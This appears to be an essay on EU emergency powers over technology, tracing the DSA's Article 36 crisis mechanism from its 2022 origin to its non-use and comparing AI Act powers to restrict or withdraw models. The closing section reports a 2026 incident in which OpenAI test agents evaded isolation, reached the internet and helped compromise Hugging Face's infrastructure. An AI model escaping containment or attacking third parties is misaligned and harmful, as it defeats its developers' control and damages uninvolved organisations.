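# The EU Digital Services Act's crisis response mechanism as a model for emergency powers over AI

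## Why did the war in Ukraine lead the EU to write emergency powers over platforms?

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on the duties of online intermediaries, lets the European Commission require the largest online platforms and search engines to act during a crisis. EU lawmakers added it in the last weeks of their negotiations in spring 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

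People who think about AI emergencies might study the crisis response mechanism, Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, because it is an emergency power over technology companies that a legislature has enacted. An emergency power is legal authority to order action quickly in exceptional circumstances, outside the ordinary enforcement procedure. A government that needed an AI company to change or withdraw a model within days would face much the same questions the EU settled in 2022: who declares the emergency, what counts as one, what officials may demand and when the power lapses. Nobody appears to have proposed an AI law explicitly modeled on Article 36, so the case for studying it rests on the similarity between the two problems.

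### The law before the war

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the DSA in December 2020. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) kept two principles from the e-Commerce Directive, the 2000 law then in force. Online services are conditionally exempt from liability for what their users post, and governments may not require them to monitor everything that passes through them. The proposal added new duties that grow with the size of the service.

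The heaviest duties fall on very large platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal study of what the law means for online advertising, lists Amazon, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Twitter and Zalando as examples and dates the first designations to April 2023. These companies must assess the risks of their services every year, take steps to reduce them and undergo independent audits. The Commission supervises them itself. Each member state also has its own DSA regulator, and these regulators sit on the European Board for Digital Services (the Board), with one vote per country.

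The 2020 proposal offered only a voluntary instrument for crises, the crisis protocol, which platforms and authorities would draw up in advance (DSA Observatory, *The DSA's crisis approach*, February 2023). Under a protocol, a platform could agree to display information from public authorities prominently, name a contact person for crisis management, or put more resources into handling complaints about illegal content.

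That was still the position when the final negotiations began. The European Parliament adopted its version of the DSA on 20 January 2022, and "trilogues" began eleven days later. In these closed meetings, small teams from Parliament, the Commission and the Council of the EU (the ministers of the national governments) settle the final wording of a law.

### The ban on Russia Today and Sputnik

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 1 March the Council adopted a ban on the Russian state media brands Russia Today (RT) and Sputnik. The ban took effect on publication the next day. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/350* (2022) names five RT channels and Sputnik, and forbids any operator to broadcast their content or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to broadcast" it, including through cable, satellite, internet providers and video-sharing platforms.

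It was unclear how far the ban applied to search engines and social networks. In those same days, Facebook, Twitter, TikTok and YouTube said they would block Russian state media accounts in Europe in response to public pressure and government requests, according to Tonight's *EU sanctions demand Google block Russian state media from search results*. Then, on 4 March, an official of the European Commission (2022) sent companies an email with a very broad reading of the ban. Under this reading, search engines had to remove every link to the two outlets, and even short text descriptions of their content, from results shown to users in the EU. Social networks had to suspend the outlets' accounts and delete ordinary users' posts that reproduced their material. Media outlets reporting on the sanctions could still show samples of the material.

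The email began by saying that it was "an informal position" and did not bind the Commission. The writer conceded that the demands were hard to reconcile with the rule against general monitoring, but defended the departure as a conscious choice, justified by the situation and the temporary nature of the ban. Tonight reported that TJ McIntyre, a law scholar at University College Dublin, called the Commission's position a "far-reaching and remarkable interpretation of the law".

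RT France challenged the ban, but the General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the case in July 2022 after an expedited procedure of less than five months. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Press Release No 132/22* (2022), the General Court held that the outbreak of war at the EU's borders was urgent enough for the Council to act without first hearing RT France. It also found the interference with RT France's business proportionate, partly because the measures were "temporary and reversible".

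The ban was meant to be temporary. The Council first set it to run until 31 July 2022, though the preamble to its regulation also said that the measures should last until Russia ended both its aggression and its propaganda against the EU. The ban was still in force four years later. In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU again widened the ban's known scope, ruling that it covers a website the public can visit free of charge. The court's *Press Release No 94/26* (2026) reports that the ruling came in a German case in which three people face criminal proceedings for showing RT videos.

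By early March 2022 the EU had shown that it could impose binding duties on platforms within a week of a crisis, but the tool it used was narrow. The ban on RT and Sputnik worked through a list of names and rested on the Council's foreign-policy powers, which suit outlets controlled by a hostile government. It could not be used against false cures in a pandemic, or against war propaganda from accounts with no tie to either outlet. It also required only removal, so a platform could comply fully without changing its recommendation algorithm or advertising system.

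### The Commission's pitch and draft Article 27a

The idea of a standing power came up at the third trilogue, in mid-March. On 22 March the Commission presented it to the member states, using slides that Luca Bertuzzi (2022) described in *DSA*, a report for the news site Euractiv. The Commission argued that the weak point of the DSA as it stood was the "anticipatory or voluntary nature" of its measures. The yearly risk assessments cover dangers that a company can foresee. The crisis protocols also depend on somebody having expected the type of crisis, and nobody has to sign them. In an unforeseen emergency, the Commission argued, a platform "may not be prepared, despite having been diligent and compliant with its obligations".

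This is a reasonable point even if the platforms act in good faith. A company might do everything the DSA requires in its autumn risk assessment and still have no plan for a war that starts in February. Under the 2020 proposal, the Commission would then have had to wait for the next yearly cycle or ask the company to act voluntarily.

The proposed remedy became draft Article 27a. Its wording has to be pieced together from Bertuzzi's account of the slides and critics' descriptions of the text. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission defined a crisis as "an objective risk of serious prejudice" to public security or public health across the EU or a significant part of it. In a crisis, the Commission could order very large platforms to assess how they might help, take suitable measures and report back. If it found the response insufficient, it could ask for more. The slides contained no details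 of what more it could ask for, or of the safeguards they mentioned.

The March episode supports another argument for the power, though Bertuzzi does not report the Commission making it. Platforms had just changed what hundreds of millions of people could find online in response to public pressure, government requests and an email that carried a disclaimer of its own authority. If officials are going to pressure platforms in an emergency anyway, there is a case for requiring them to do it through a formal decision that the public can read and a company can challenge in court.

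### The objections

On 12 April a coalition of civil society groups replied with the *Public statement on new crisis response mechanism and other last minute additions* (2022) from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. The dated document has 15 signatories, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two national branches of Wikimedia. EDRi kept the list open, and its web page, *A new crisis response mechanism for the DSA*, gives a total of 38.

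The groups supported the goal of getting platforms "to do the right thing in times of crisis", but their first objection was that the Commission would decide alone. It could "unilaterally declare an EU-wide state of emergency" and judge for itself whether its measures were necessary and proportionate, and it would not be accountable to anyone until someone sued. The groups wanted Parliament to review any declaration of a crisis as soon as possible, and an independent court to assess the measures at short, regular intervals while they lasted.

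The groups also found the definition of a crisis too loose. The draft covered pandemics, terrorism and even "emerging conflicts". They proposed limiting it to threats capable of "seriously destabilising the fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures" of the EU, wording borrowed from an earlier judgment of the Court of Justice. A bad flu season or a single terrorist attack might well pose a serious risk to public health or security without coming anywhere near that threshold.

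The draft also had no time limit, so the groups asked for a short sunset clause (a date on which measures lapse unless renewed), subject to Parliament's review. They cited France, where the state of emergency after the 2015 terrorist attacks lasted two years and many of its measures became ordinary law. The RT ban is consistent with their argument, since the Council adopted it for five months and later extended it.

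A more basic objection was that the EU did not need the power at all. European human rights case law allows emergency measures only where normal ones are "plainly inadequate", and the signatories argued that large platforms can almost always respond to a crisis under their own terms of service. Platforms did move fast in March, which supports this argument. But governments had been asking them to, and companies acting under their own terms can also refuse, which was the Commission's complaint about voluntary measures.

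Finally, EDRi and its co-signatories argued that a handful of negotiators were acting outside their mandates by adding emergency powers for the Commission in a closed trilogue. Neither Parliament nor the Council had included these powers in its negotiating position. The other 700 or so members of Parliament would vote only on the whole DSA, and few would reject it over one article.

The DSA Human Rights Alliance's *Don’t compromise on the protection of fundamental rights in the ongoing negotiations*, a letter on behalf of 27 organisations, backed firm EU action on platforms in wartime but objected that the Commission could demand "an undefined specific set of measures". Zach Meyers, a researcher quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *EU on cusp of deal to force tech giants to tackle disinformation* (2022), thought the late proposal upset the DSA's balance between fighting disinformation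 and protecting speech. Meyers also worried that large-scale removals on the big platforms could drive users to smaller ones that face less scrutiny.

### What the negotiators changed

The final trilogue opened on 22 April and produced a deal by the next day. The Council's announcement, as reproduced in Ethics and Technology's *Digital Services Act Council and European Parliament provisional agreement*, linked the new crisis response article to the Russian aggression and the "manipulation of online information". By then the negotiators had rewritten the article in several places, and it later became Article 36.

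| Point in dispute | Draft of March and April 2022 | Final Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Who triggers the power | The Commission alone | The Commission, on the Board's recommendation |
| What counts as a crisis | An "objective risk of serious prejudice" to public security or public health | "Extraordinary circumstances" that lead to a "serious threat" to public security or public health |
| How long measures last | No limit | Three months, with a possible extension |
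| Who judges necessity | The Commission | The Commission |
| Parliament's vote on whether a crisis exists | None | None |

The most important of these changes is that the Commission can no longer start the procedure without the Board's recommendation. The DSA Observatory thinks the Board's involvement may make a crisis decision more legitimate, since every national regulator has a say. But the check is modest, because the Board decides by simple majority and is made up of regulators, while the signatories had asked for a check by a parliament and a court.

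The three-month limit answers the complaint about duration more directly. Parliament's negotiators evidently thought it worth publicizing, since they included it in the short list of achievements in their press release, which IEU Monitoring (2022) reproduces. But extending the measures is again up to the Commission and the Board, though the groups had wanted Parliament to review any extension.

The critics won very little on the definition. Article 36 drops the word "objective" from the wording on the slides, and a "serious threat" to public health is hardly narrower than a risk of serious prejudice to it, although "extraordinary circumstances" sounds stricter. The recital that explains the article, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, still lists "emerging conflicts" among its examples. It is also looser than Article 36, which requires circumstances that lead to a serious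 threat, because it includes circumstances that "can lead to" one. The DSA Observatory concluded that the threshold for action remains low, and asked whether the use of these powers might become "anything but exceptional" when crises follow one another so closely.

The final version of Article 36 did somewhat more to address the complaint about undefined measures. It refers to lists of possible measures elsewhere in the DSA and lets companies choose among them, although some entries, such as "adapting content moderation processes", are very vague. The groups had also asked for transparency about the private talks in which officials and platforms would decide what to do. The article provides for these talks, and the DSA Observatory expects the Commission to use them to nudge companies privately towards the measures it prefers.

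No redrafting could have met the objection about mandates. In *The EU must hold VLOPs accountable*, its response to the April deal, the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the DSA as a whole but deplored the "brash inclusion" of the crisis mechanism. Parliament approved the full text on 5 July 2022. Patrick Breyer, a member of Parliament who had sat in on the trilogues, later wrote in *Digital Services Act DSA (Archive)* of "take-it-or-leave-it compromises and last minute changes", largely as the 38 organisations had predicted in April.

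## How does Article 36 work, and has it been used?

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any decisions under Article 36. No company or court has tested the procedure, so most of what is known about it comes from the wording of the law.

### Who can declare a crisis, and when

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public health or security across the EU or in "significant parts" of it. Recital 91, in the law's preamble, gives armed conflict, terrorism, pandemics and natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes as examples. It does not mention elections or financial panics, so the Commission would have to argue that such an event threatened public security. The law does not define "significant parts", but the inclusion of earthquakes and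 hurricanes suggests that a disaster in one or two countries might be enough.

The recital's "can lead to" would let the Commission act because a threat might develop, while the article's "lead to" requires that the threat already exist, even if no harm has happened yet. The difference would matter if troops were massing at a border and nobody knew whether they would cross it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the article's stricter wording should apply.

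The Commission also needs a recommendation from the Board. It is well placed to get one because it chairs the Board, convenes the meetings and prepares the agenda, though it has no vote. Once the chair asks for a recommendation, the national regulators must vote within 48 hours. This is feasible because the European Board for Digital Services' *Annual Work Plan Q4/2025 to Q4/2026* provides for ad hoc online meetings, but it leaves regulators little time to check the Commission's account of an emergency. A vote in favor does not oblige the Commission to act.

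The Commission can issue a crisis decision under Article 36 without showing that a platform has broken the law. Its other urgent power over platforms, the interim measure, requires at least a prima facie finding of a breach. The DSA also gives the platform no right to a hearing beforehand, because the law's hearing rules cover findings of non-compliance and penalties but not crisis decisions.

Only very large platforms and search engines can receive an Article 36 decision. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a law professor's running summary. The heaviest DSA duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, so Article 36 should apply to ChatGPT from about December 2026.

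### What a decision can require

A decision can require a company to do one or more of three things:

1. Assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, or is likely to, and how.
2. Identify and apply "specific, effective and proportionate measures" to prevent, eliminate or limit that contribution.
3. Report to the Commission, by a set date or at regular intervals, on the assessment, the measures and their effects.

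The second duty depends on the first, because the measures must address the contribution that the company's own assessment has identified. A company that finds no significant contribution therefore formally has nothing to address. The Commission could demand data and information to dispute the finding, but that would take time.

The Commission must make sure the required actions are "strictly necessary, justified and proportionate", taking into account the gravity of the threat, the urgency and the rights of everyone affected. It must set a reasonable deadline for the measures. After adopting the decision, it must notify the company, publish the decision and invite the Board's views, all without undue delay. It then monitors the measures and reports to the Board at least once a month.

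Under paragraph 5, the company chooses the measures. It might change its recommendation algorithm, limit advertisements, display official information prominently or do something else. The Commission may discuss the choice with the company. If the Commission finds the measures ineffective or disproportionate, it can consult the Board and then require the company to review them.

It is unclear how much requiring a review achieves. The DSA Observatory notes that a company could technically carry out the review and leave its measures unchanged. On the Board's recommendation, the Commission can revoke a decision and require a company to stop applying its measures, but it cannot impose a measure that the company has rejected.

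### An invented example

Suppose a new virus spreads through five EU countries in February 2027, and videos recommending a poisonous home remedy are widely shared on a large video platform called Vidora.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | As chair, the Commission asks the Board for a recommendation. |
| 3 March | The Board votes 16 to 9 in favor, just within the 48 hours. |
| 5 March | The Commission adopts and publishes its decision. Vidora must assess its role, apply measures by 12 March and report every two weeks until 4 June. |
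| 12 March | Vidora reports that its algorithm helped to spread the videos. It stops recommending them and shows official health advice above related search results. |
| 5 April | The Commission gives the Board its first monthly report. The videos still get a million views a day because users share links to them. |
| 9 April | After consulting the Board, the Commission requires a review. Vidora adds warning labels but declines to delete the videos. |
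| 2 June | The Board recommends an extension. |
| 4 June | The Commission extends the measures by three months. |
| 4 September | The measures lapse. |
| 30 December | The Commission reports to Parliament and the Council, three months after the outbreak ended. |

The 48-hour limit applies only to the first vote, so the Board could have taken longer to vote on the extension in June. Parliament and the Council have no vote at any point. The Commission must report to them yearly after it adopts a decision, and again three months after the crisis ends. In this example, the measures end almost four months before the first report arrives, though members of Parliament could have read the published decision in March.

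It is unclear whether the Commission could have extended the measures again in September. Paragraph 8 lets it extend the original period "by a period of no more than three months" but does not specify how many times. A single extension, for a total of six months, seems the better reading, because Article 36 lacks the wording used elsewhere in the DSA for open-ended renewal. Interim measures "may be renewed" for as long as necessary, and the Commission's power to adopt certain detailed rules extends automatically "for periods of an identical duration".

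However, nothing in the article stops the Commission from adopting a new decision about the same crisis. The Commission would need another vote of the Board and would have to show again that the measures were strictly necessary. If most of the regulators kept agreeing, the measures could last as long as the crisis did. The yearly reporting duty suggests that the drafters expected some crises to last more than a year.

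### What happens if a company refuses

If Vidora ignored the decision, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine would be €6 billion.

The DSA's article on fines mentions companies that defy interim measures or break binding commitments, but not companies that defy crisis decisions. To impose that fine, the Commission would have to treat the refusal as a breach of the DSA's "relevant provisions". That reading is probably correct, since Peers lists compliance with a crisis decision among the duties of the largest services. Before fining the company, the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 14 days for a reply.

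A company that defies an interim measure can immediately face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. If it defies a crisis decision, the Commission must first adopt a separate non-compliance decision, and can impose these penalties only if the company disobeys that too. The non-compliance decision also starts a remedial procedure in which the company drafts an action plan, the Board has a month to comment on it, and the Commission has another month to judge it.

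Enforcement proceedings could easily outlast the crisis measures. The Commission adopted its first non-compliance decision under the DSA in December 2025, more than two years after the law began to bind the largest platforms. An emergency case would presumably move faster, but it would have to be much faster to produce a fine within three months. The threat of a fine should therefore influence a company that plans to stay in the EU market and expects to pay eventually, but it would do little to stop one determined to hold out for a few weeks.

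A company that wanted to challenge a decision would also have too little time. RT France's case, though expedited, lasted longer than a three-month crisis decision would. A company can ask a judge to suspend a decision while the case is pending, but a suspension is hard to win and keep. Peers reports that Amazon obtained an order delaying one of its DSA duties, but the Court of Justice overturned it on appeal.

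### What the Commission has done instead

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent footage and false claims spread quickly on the large platforms. Article 36 already applied to the first services on the Commission's list, and this would have been an obvious first occasion to use it. But the Commission could not do so because the Board did not exist yet. Member states had until 17 February 2024 to appoint the regulators who would sit on the Board.

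Instead, Commissioner Thierry Breton sent public letters to X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and on 12 October the Commission sent X a formal request for information. On 20 October the Commission adopted Recommendation 2023/2425, a non-binding text that urged member states to name their regulators early and have them work together as an informal network when illegal content spread during an incident. The Commission was relying on pressure and voluntary cooperation, as it had in March 2022.

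The Board has existed since February 2024, and there is still no sign of a crisis decision. Peers, who updated the summary in October 2026, mentions the duty to comply with such decisions but gives no example of one. The Board's work plan includes preparing for crises but does not name Article 36. This does not prove that the mechanism has never been used, but the Commission has to publish every crisis decision, and people would very likely have noticed an emergency order to Meta or TikTok.

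In March 2026 the Commission activated a "rapid response" system for Hungary's election on 12 April, to run until a week after the vote. The system is part of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which companies sign voluntarily. It gives fact-checkers and civil society groups a fast channel for flagging content to platforms, which then decide what to do under their own rules. Some reports may give the impression that the Commission was using its crisis powers. Brussels Signal's *EC launches DSA crackdown on ‘disinformation’ ahead of Hungary elections* (2026), for example, described the system as a way for the Commission to require swift action from platforms.

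### Crisis protocols and the Democracy Shield

The DSA's other crisis instrument is the voluntary crisis protocol in Article 48. Such protocols predate the DSA, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022) draws lessons from earlier ones against violent extremism online. Under Article 48, the Board may recommend that the Commission start work on a protocol, and the Commission then encourages platforms to help write and test it. A protocol should set out what kind of event activates it, what each participant will do, how long the measures last and how it protects free expression. It should also provide for a public report afterwards.

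These are sensible things to settle before an emergency, and Article 36 leaves several of them open. But if a protocol works badly, the Commission can only ask the participants to revise it. It has some leverage over very large platforms that sign one, because yearly independent audits check whether they have kept their commitments. The DSA Observatory adds that a broken commitment could count against a company under its ordinary duty to reduce risks, and could eventually lead to a fine.

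The most recent plan is the DSA "incidents and crisis protocol" that the European Commission promised in its *European Democracy Shield*, a policy paper published on 12 November 2025. The protocol should help the competent authorities coordinate with each other, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) says the plan is for EU and national authorities to respond faster to events such as election interference or cross-border disinformation campaigns. That makes it closer to the informal network of October 2023 than to an Article 48 protocol, in which the platforms themselves take on commitments.

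The Commission was still preparing the protocol with the Board at the end of November 2025, and it does not appear to have published a finished version since. Under the Board's work plan, which runs to the end of 2026, national regulators can get help setting up their own incident response protocols.

Critics disagree about whether the Shield is too weak or too strong. In *The European Democracy Shield*, Quaritsch (2025) counts roughly 50 action points, most of them promises of voluntary coordination and guidance, and argues that the proposals are too small to match the rhetoric. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, warns that the Shield could protect "a powerful supranational bureaucracy from dissent and accountability". Quaritsch's criticism seems more accurate for the protocol so far, because a plan for authorities to coordinate gives them no new power over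 speech. The Heritage Foundation's concern would be more serious if officials used the protocol to agree on private requests to platforms.

### Why has nobody used it?

One explanation is restraint by the Commission, which may have concluded that its ordinary powers were enough. The law allows crisis decisions only where they are strictly necessary. Companies must assess risks, including those to public security and public health, every year and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These duties were not yet in force when the Commission asked for a crisis power in March 2022. The war that had prompted Article 36 was still going on when the power became usable in February 2024, so the Commission could have used it then if it had been eager to declare emergencies.

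The Commission may have reasons other than principle for its restraint, though. The DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) discusses why DSA enforcement has taken so long and how geopolitics affects the Commission's decisions. Most of the best-known platforms are American. If the Commission hesitates to fine them for ordinary breaches, it may well be even more hesitant to announce that they are contributing to a crisis.

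The other explanation is that Article 36 is not worth the trouble. The process can be fast, since the Board can vote in two days, but the Commission has to win that vote, justify the decision and publish it. In return, it gets an assessment, a report and measures that the company has chosen. It can get much of that without a vote, by requesting information or writing a stern letter.

The second explanation seems more convincing, although the public record fits both. To decide between them, it would help to know whether the Commission ever asked the Board for a recommendation and lost the vote, or drafted a decision and dropped it. The Board publishes the agendas and minutes of its meetings, and a failed attempt would probably appear in them.

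If the second explanation is right, the critics of 2022 worried about the wrong danger, or about only one of two, when they feared that the Commission would declare emergencies too readily. The Commission has instead relied on letters, requests and voluntary systems, which do not need the Board's approval, do not expire after three months and do not have to pass a test of strict necessity.

### Vague terms and free expression

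Objections to the text of Article 36 remain despite its disuse, and several concern what counts as reliable information. Platforms may respond to a crisis by promoting "trusted information", but the DSA Observatory points out that the law does not specify who decides which sources qualify. The Observatory cites Council of Europe guidance that advises states to avoid obliging platforms to carry specific content, and to leave them considerable freedom in how they give prominence to information of public interest. Article 36 would be hard to apply if a government were itself spreading false reassurance about an epidemic, because the DSA names national authorities as a source of the information that platforms should display.

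The company's freedom to choose its measures helps protect speech, since officials cannot use a crisis decision to order the removal of a particular post or account merely because they dislike it. But it also makes it harder to tell who is responsible when lawful posts disappear, because the Commission can say it never asked for their removal and the company can say it was carrying out a binding decision.

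A company might also remove too much content, because it fears a large fine for doing too little more than a penalty for doing too much. To counter this, the law requires companies to take account of fundamental rights and the Commission to make sure that their measures are proportionate. Whether that is enough would depend on how closely the Commission checked for excessive removals during an emergency, when political pressure would mostly be to remove more.

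The EU could revisit the crisis response mechanism in its evaluation of the whole DSA. The Commission invited comments for the evaluation on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish it by November 2027. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists several provisions for particular attention, including complaint handling and codes of conduct, but not the crisis response mechanism.

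## What can governments already do about an AI model in an emergency?

Article 36 covers AI only when it is part of a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated. The EU has separate powers over AI models themselves under the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The United States has no comparable law, but in June 2026 its government issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users.

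### How far Article 36 reaches AI

A crisis decision concerns how a designated service works and how people use it, so it can cover an AI feature inside that service. On the social network X, for example, users can tag the chatbot Grok in posts, chat with it in a tab and publish the images it makes. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, argues that X may well have to include Grok in its yearly risk assessment as a "related system". The argument rests partly on recital 118 of the AI Act, which places general-purpose AI models embedded in designated platforms under the DSA's rules on risk. In an epidemic, the Commission could therefore probably require X to assess Grok's medical answers and deal with any that worsened the crisis. X might object that Article 36, unlike the article on risk assessments, mentions services but not related systems.

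The DSA is harder to apply to chatbots that have their own website or app. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) warned in April that the Commission might be able to act against X but not necessarily against Grok itself. The Commission narrowed this gap when it designated ChatGPT in August. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

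It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people use the chat function, which does not necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system, but the Commission has not settled whether it is one. If ChatGPT recommended a poisonous remedy without searching the web, OpenAI could argue that the advice did not come from the designated search engine.

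A crisis decision about ChatGPT would not apply to the products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, or to a model that OpenAI was still testing.

### The AI Act's ordinary powers

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers such as humans losing control of a model. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles most of the enforcement.

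Under Article 90 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a case can start when a scientific panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" because it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). It resembles the Board's recommendation under Article 36 of the DSA, except that it comes from independent experts and the Commission can act without an alert.

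The Commission can then demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, lets evaluators ask for the source code, the model weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Evaluators can also make the provider switch off logs that would record their activity. By contrast, Article 36 of the DSA has the company assess its own contribution to the crisis.

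Article 93 contains the strongest powers. According to the official text, the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to do any of the following "where necessary and appropriate":

1. Comply with certain basic duties, such as documenting the model.
2. Reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it.
3. Restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

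The article describes these measures as requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, half of what the DSA would allow. Before imposing any fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

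This power is still unusual internationally. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from several countries. Article 93 was the only binding provision among them for halting a general-purpose model, as opposed to a product or service built on one.

Article 93 sets no deadlines. A cautious Commission would request information, evaluate the model and talk to the provider before asking for a withdrawal, which could take months. But the text does not require that order. Only the second kind of measure depends on an evaluation, and talks with the provider are optional.

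### Urgent orders, and the provider that has broken no rule

The Commission gave itself a faster power for urgent cases. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. This power resembles the interim measures in Article 70 of the DSA, with several differences.

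| | DSA, Article 70 | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive an order | Very large platforms and search engines | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Ground for urgency | Risk of serious damage to the service's users | Risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests |
| Finding required | Prima facie infringement | Prima facie infringement |
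| When the Commission can act | During proceedings that may end in a non-compliance decision | Before it opens proceedings that may end in a fine |
| Duration | A set period, renewable | Not specified |
| Penalty for defiance | Fines and daily penalties | None specified |

The AI Act's power to order interim measures is broader than the DSA's. It protects people who have never used the model, which matters if the danger is a cyberattack, and the order has no expiry date. But the power is loosely drafted and, read literally, applies only before the Commission opens proceedings, so the Commission would lose it by starting a formal case. The Act's four grounds for fines also don't include defying an interim measure. To penalize defiance, the Commission would probably have to repeat the order as a request under Article 93 or fine the provider for the underlying infringement.

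The Commission's authority to create this power is also debatable. Article 5(3) is part of an implementing regulation, which the Commission adopts after consulting a committee of national representatives, without a vote by Parliament or the Council. Such a regulation may fill in the details of a law but may not add essential elements to it. This one cites as its legal basis two provisions of the AI Act, which concern the arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A provider could argue that a ban on selling its main product goes beyond such arrangements. The Commission's best answer would be that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out the procedure for doing so quickly.

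No one seems to have publicly disputed this yet. The clause was already in the draft, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, and the public had four weeks to comment in March and April 2026. The first provider to receive an order would have a strong reason to raise the point in court.

A more serious limitation is that an interim measure under Article 5(3) requires an apparent infringement, and a model can be dangerous even when its provider has followed the rules. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly, applies every safeguard that experts recommend and releases it. A week later, people find a way to make the model help them attack hospital computers. Article 36 was written for emergencies like this, in which nobody need be at fault, but it does not apply to models.

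For the most advanced models, this gap may be fairly small in practice. The duty to reduce systemic risks is broad, and the Commission could treat the trick as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. If the company learned of the problem and left the model online unchanged, the Commission could easily find a prima facie infringement. The gap is wider for less advanced general-purpose models, because their providers have no duty to reduce systemic risks.

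Article 93 might fill the gap, since its wording on restricting or withdrawing a model does not mention an infringement. But no court has ruled on that reading, and a provider could argue that "necessary and appropriate" implies an infringement. The AI Act explicitly addresses the problem for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses. As Perez explains, Article 82 requires national authorities to act when such a system complies with the law but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

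Governments can also act without a breach under two Asian laws that Perez describes. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities require a temporary suspension or recall after a serious incident.

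### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them helped compromise the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and that OpenAI revealed five days later that its own agents were responsible. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

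The Commission's enforcement powers did not start until August, so it could not have ordered anything at the time. Even with those powers, it could not have stopped the attack, because it would not have known which provider to send an order to. Hugging Face's own security team was the only effective defense.

The powers would have been more useful after 21 July. The Commission could have demanded records, evaluated both models and perhaps kept the unreleased one off the EU market. But that would not have stopped OpenAI from testing it further. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), suggests a more direct measure, restricting a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the safety issues. Pandit also notes that a company facing a market restriction can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one.

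It is also disputed whether the AI Act applies to such a test at all. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes testing. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research before their release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that agents attacking a real company count as such testing. But the Act's definition of real-world testing describes planned trials outside the laboratory, and these agents had escaped.

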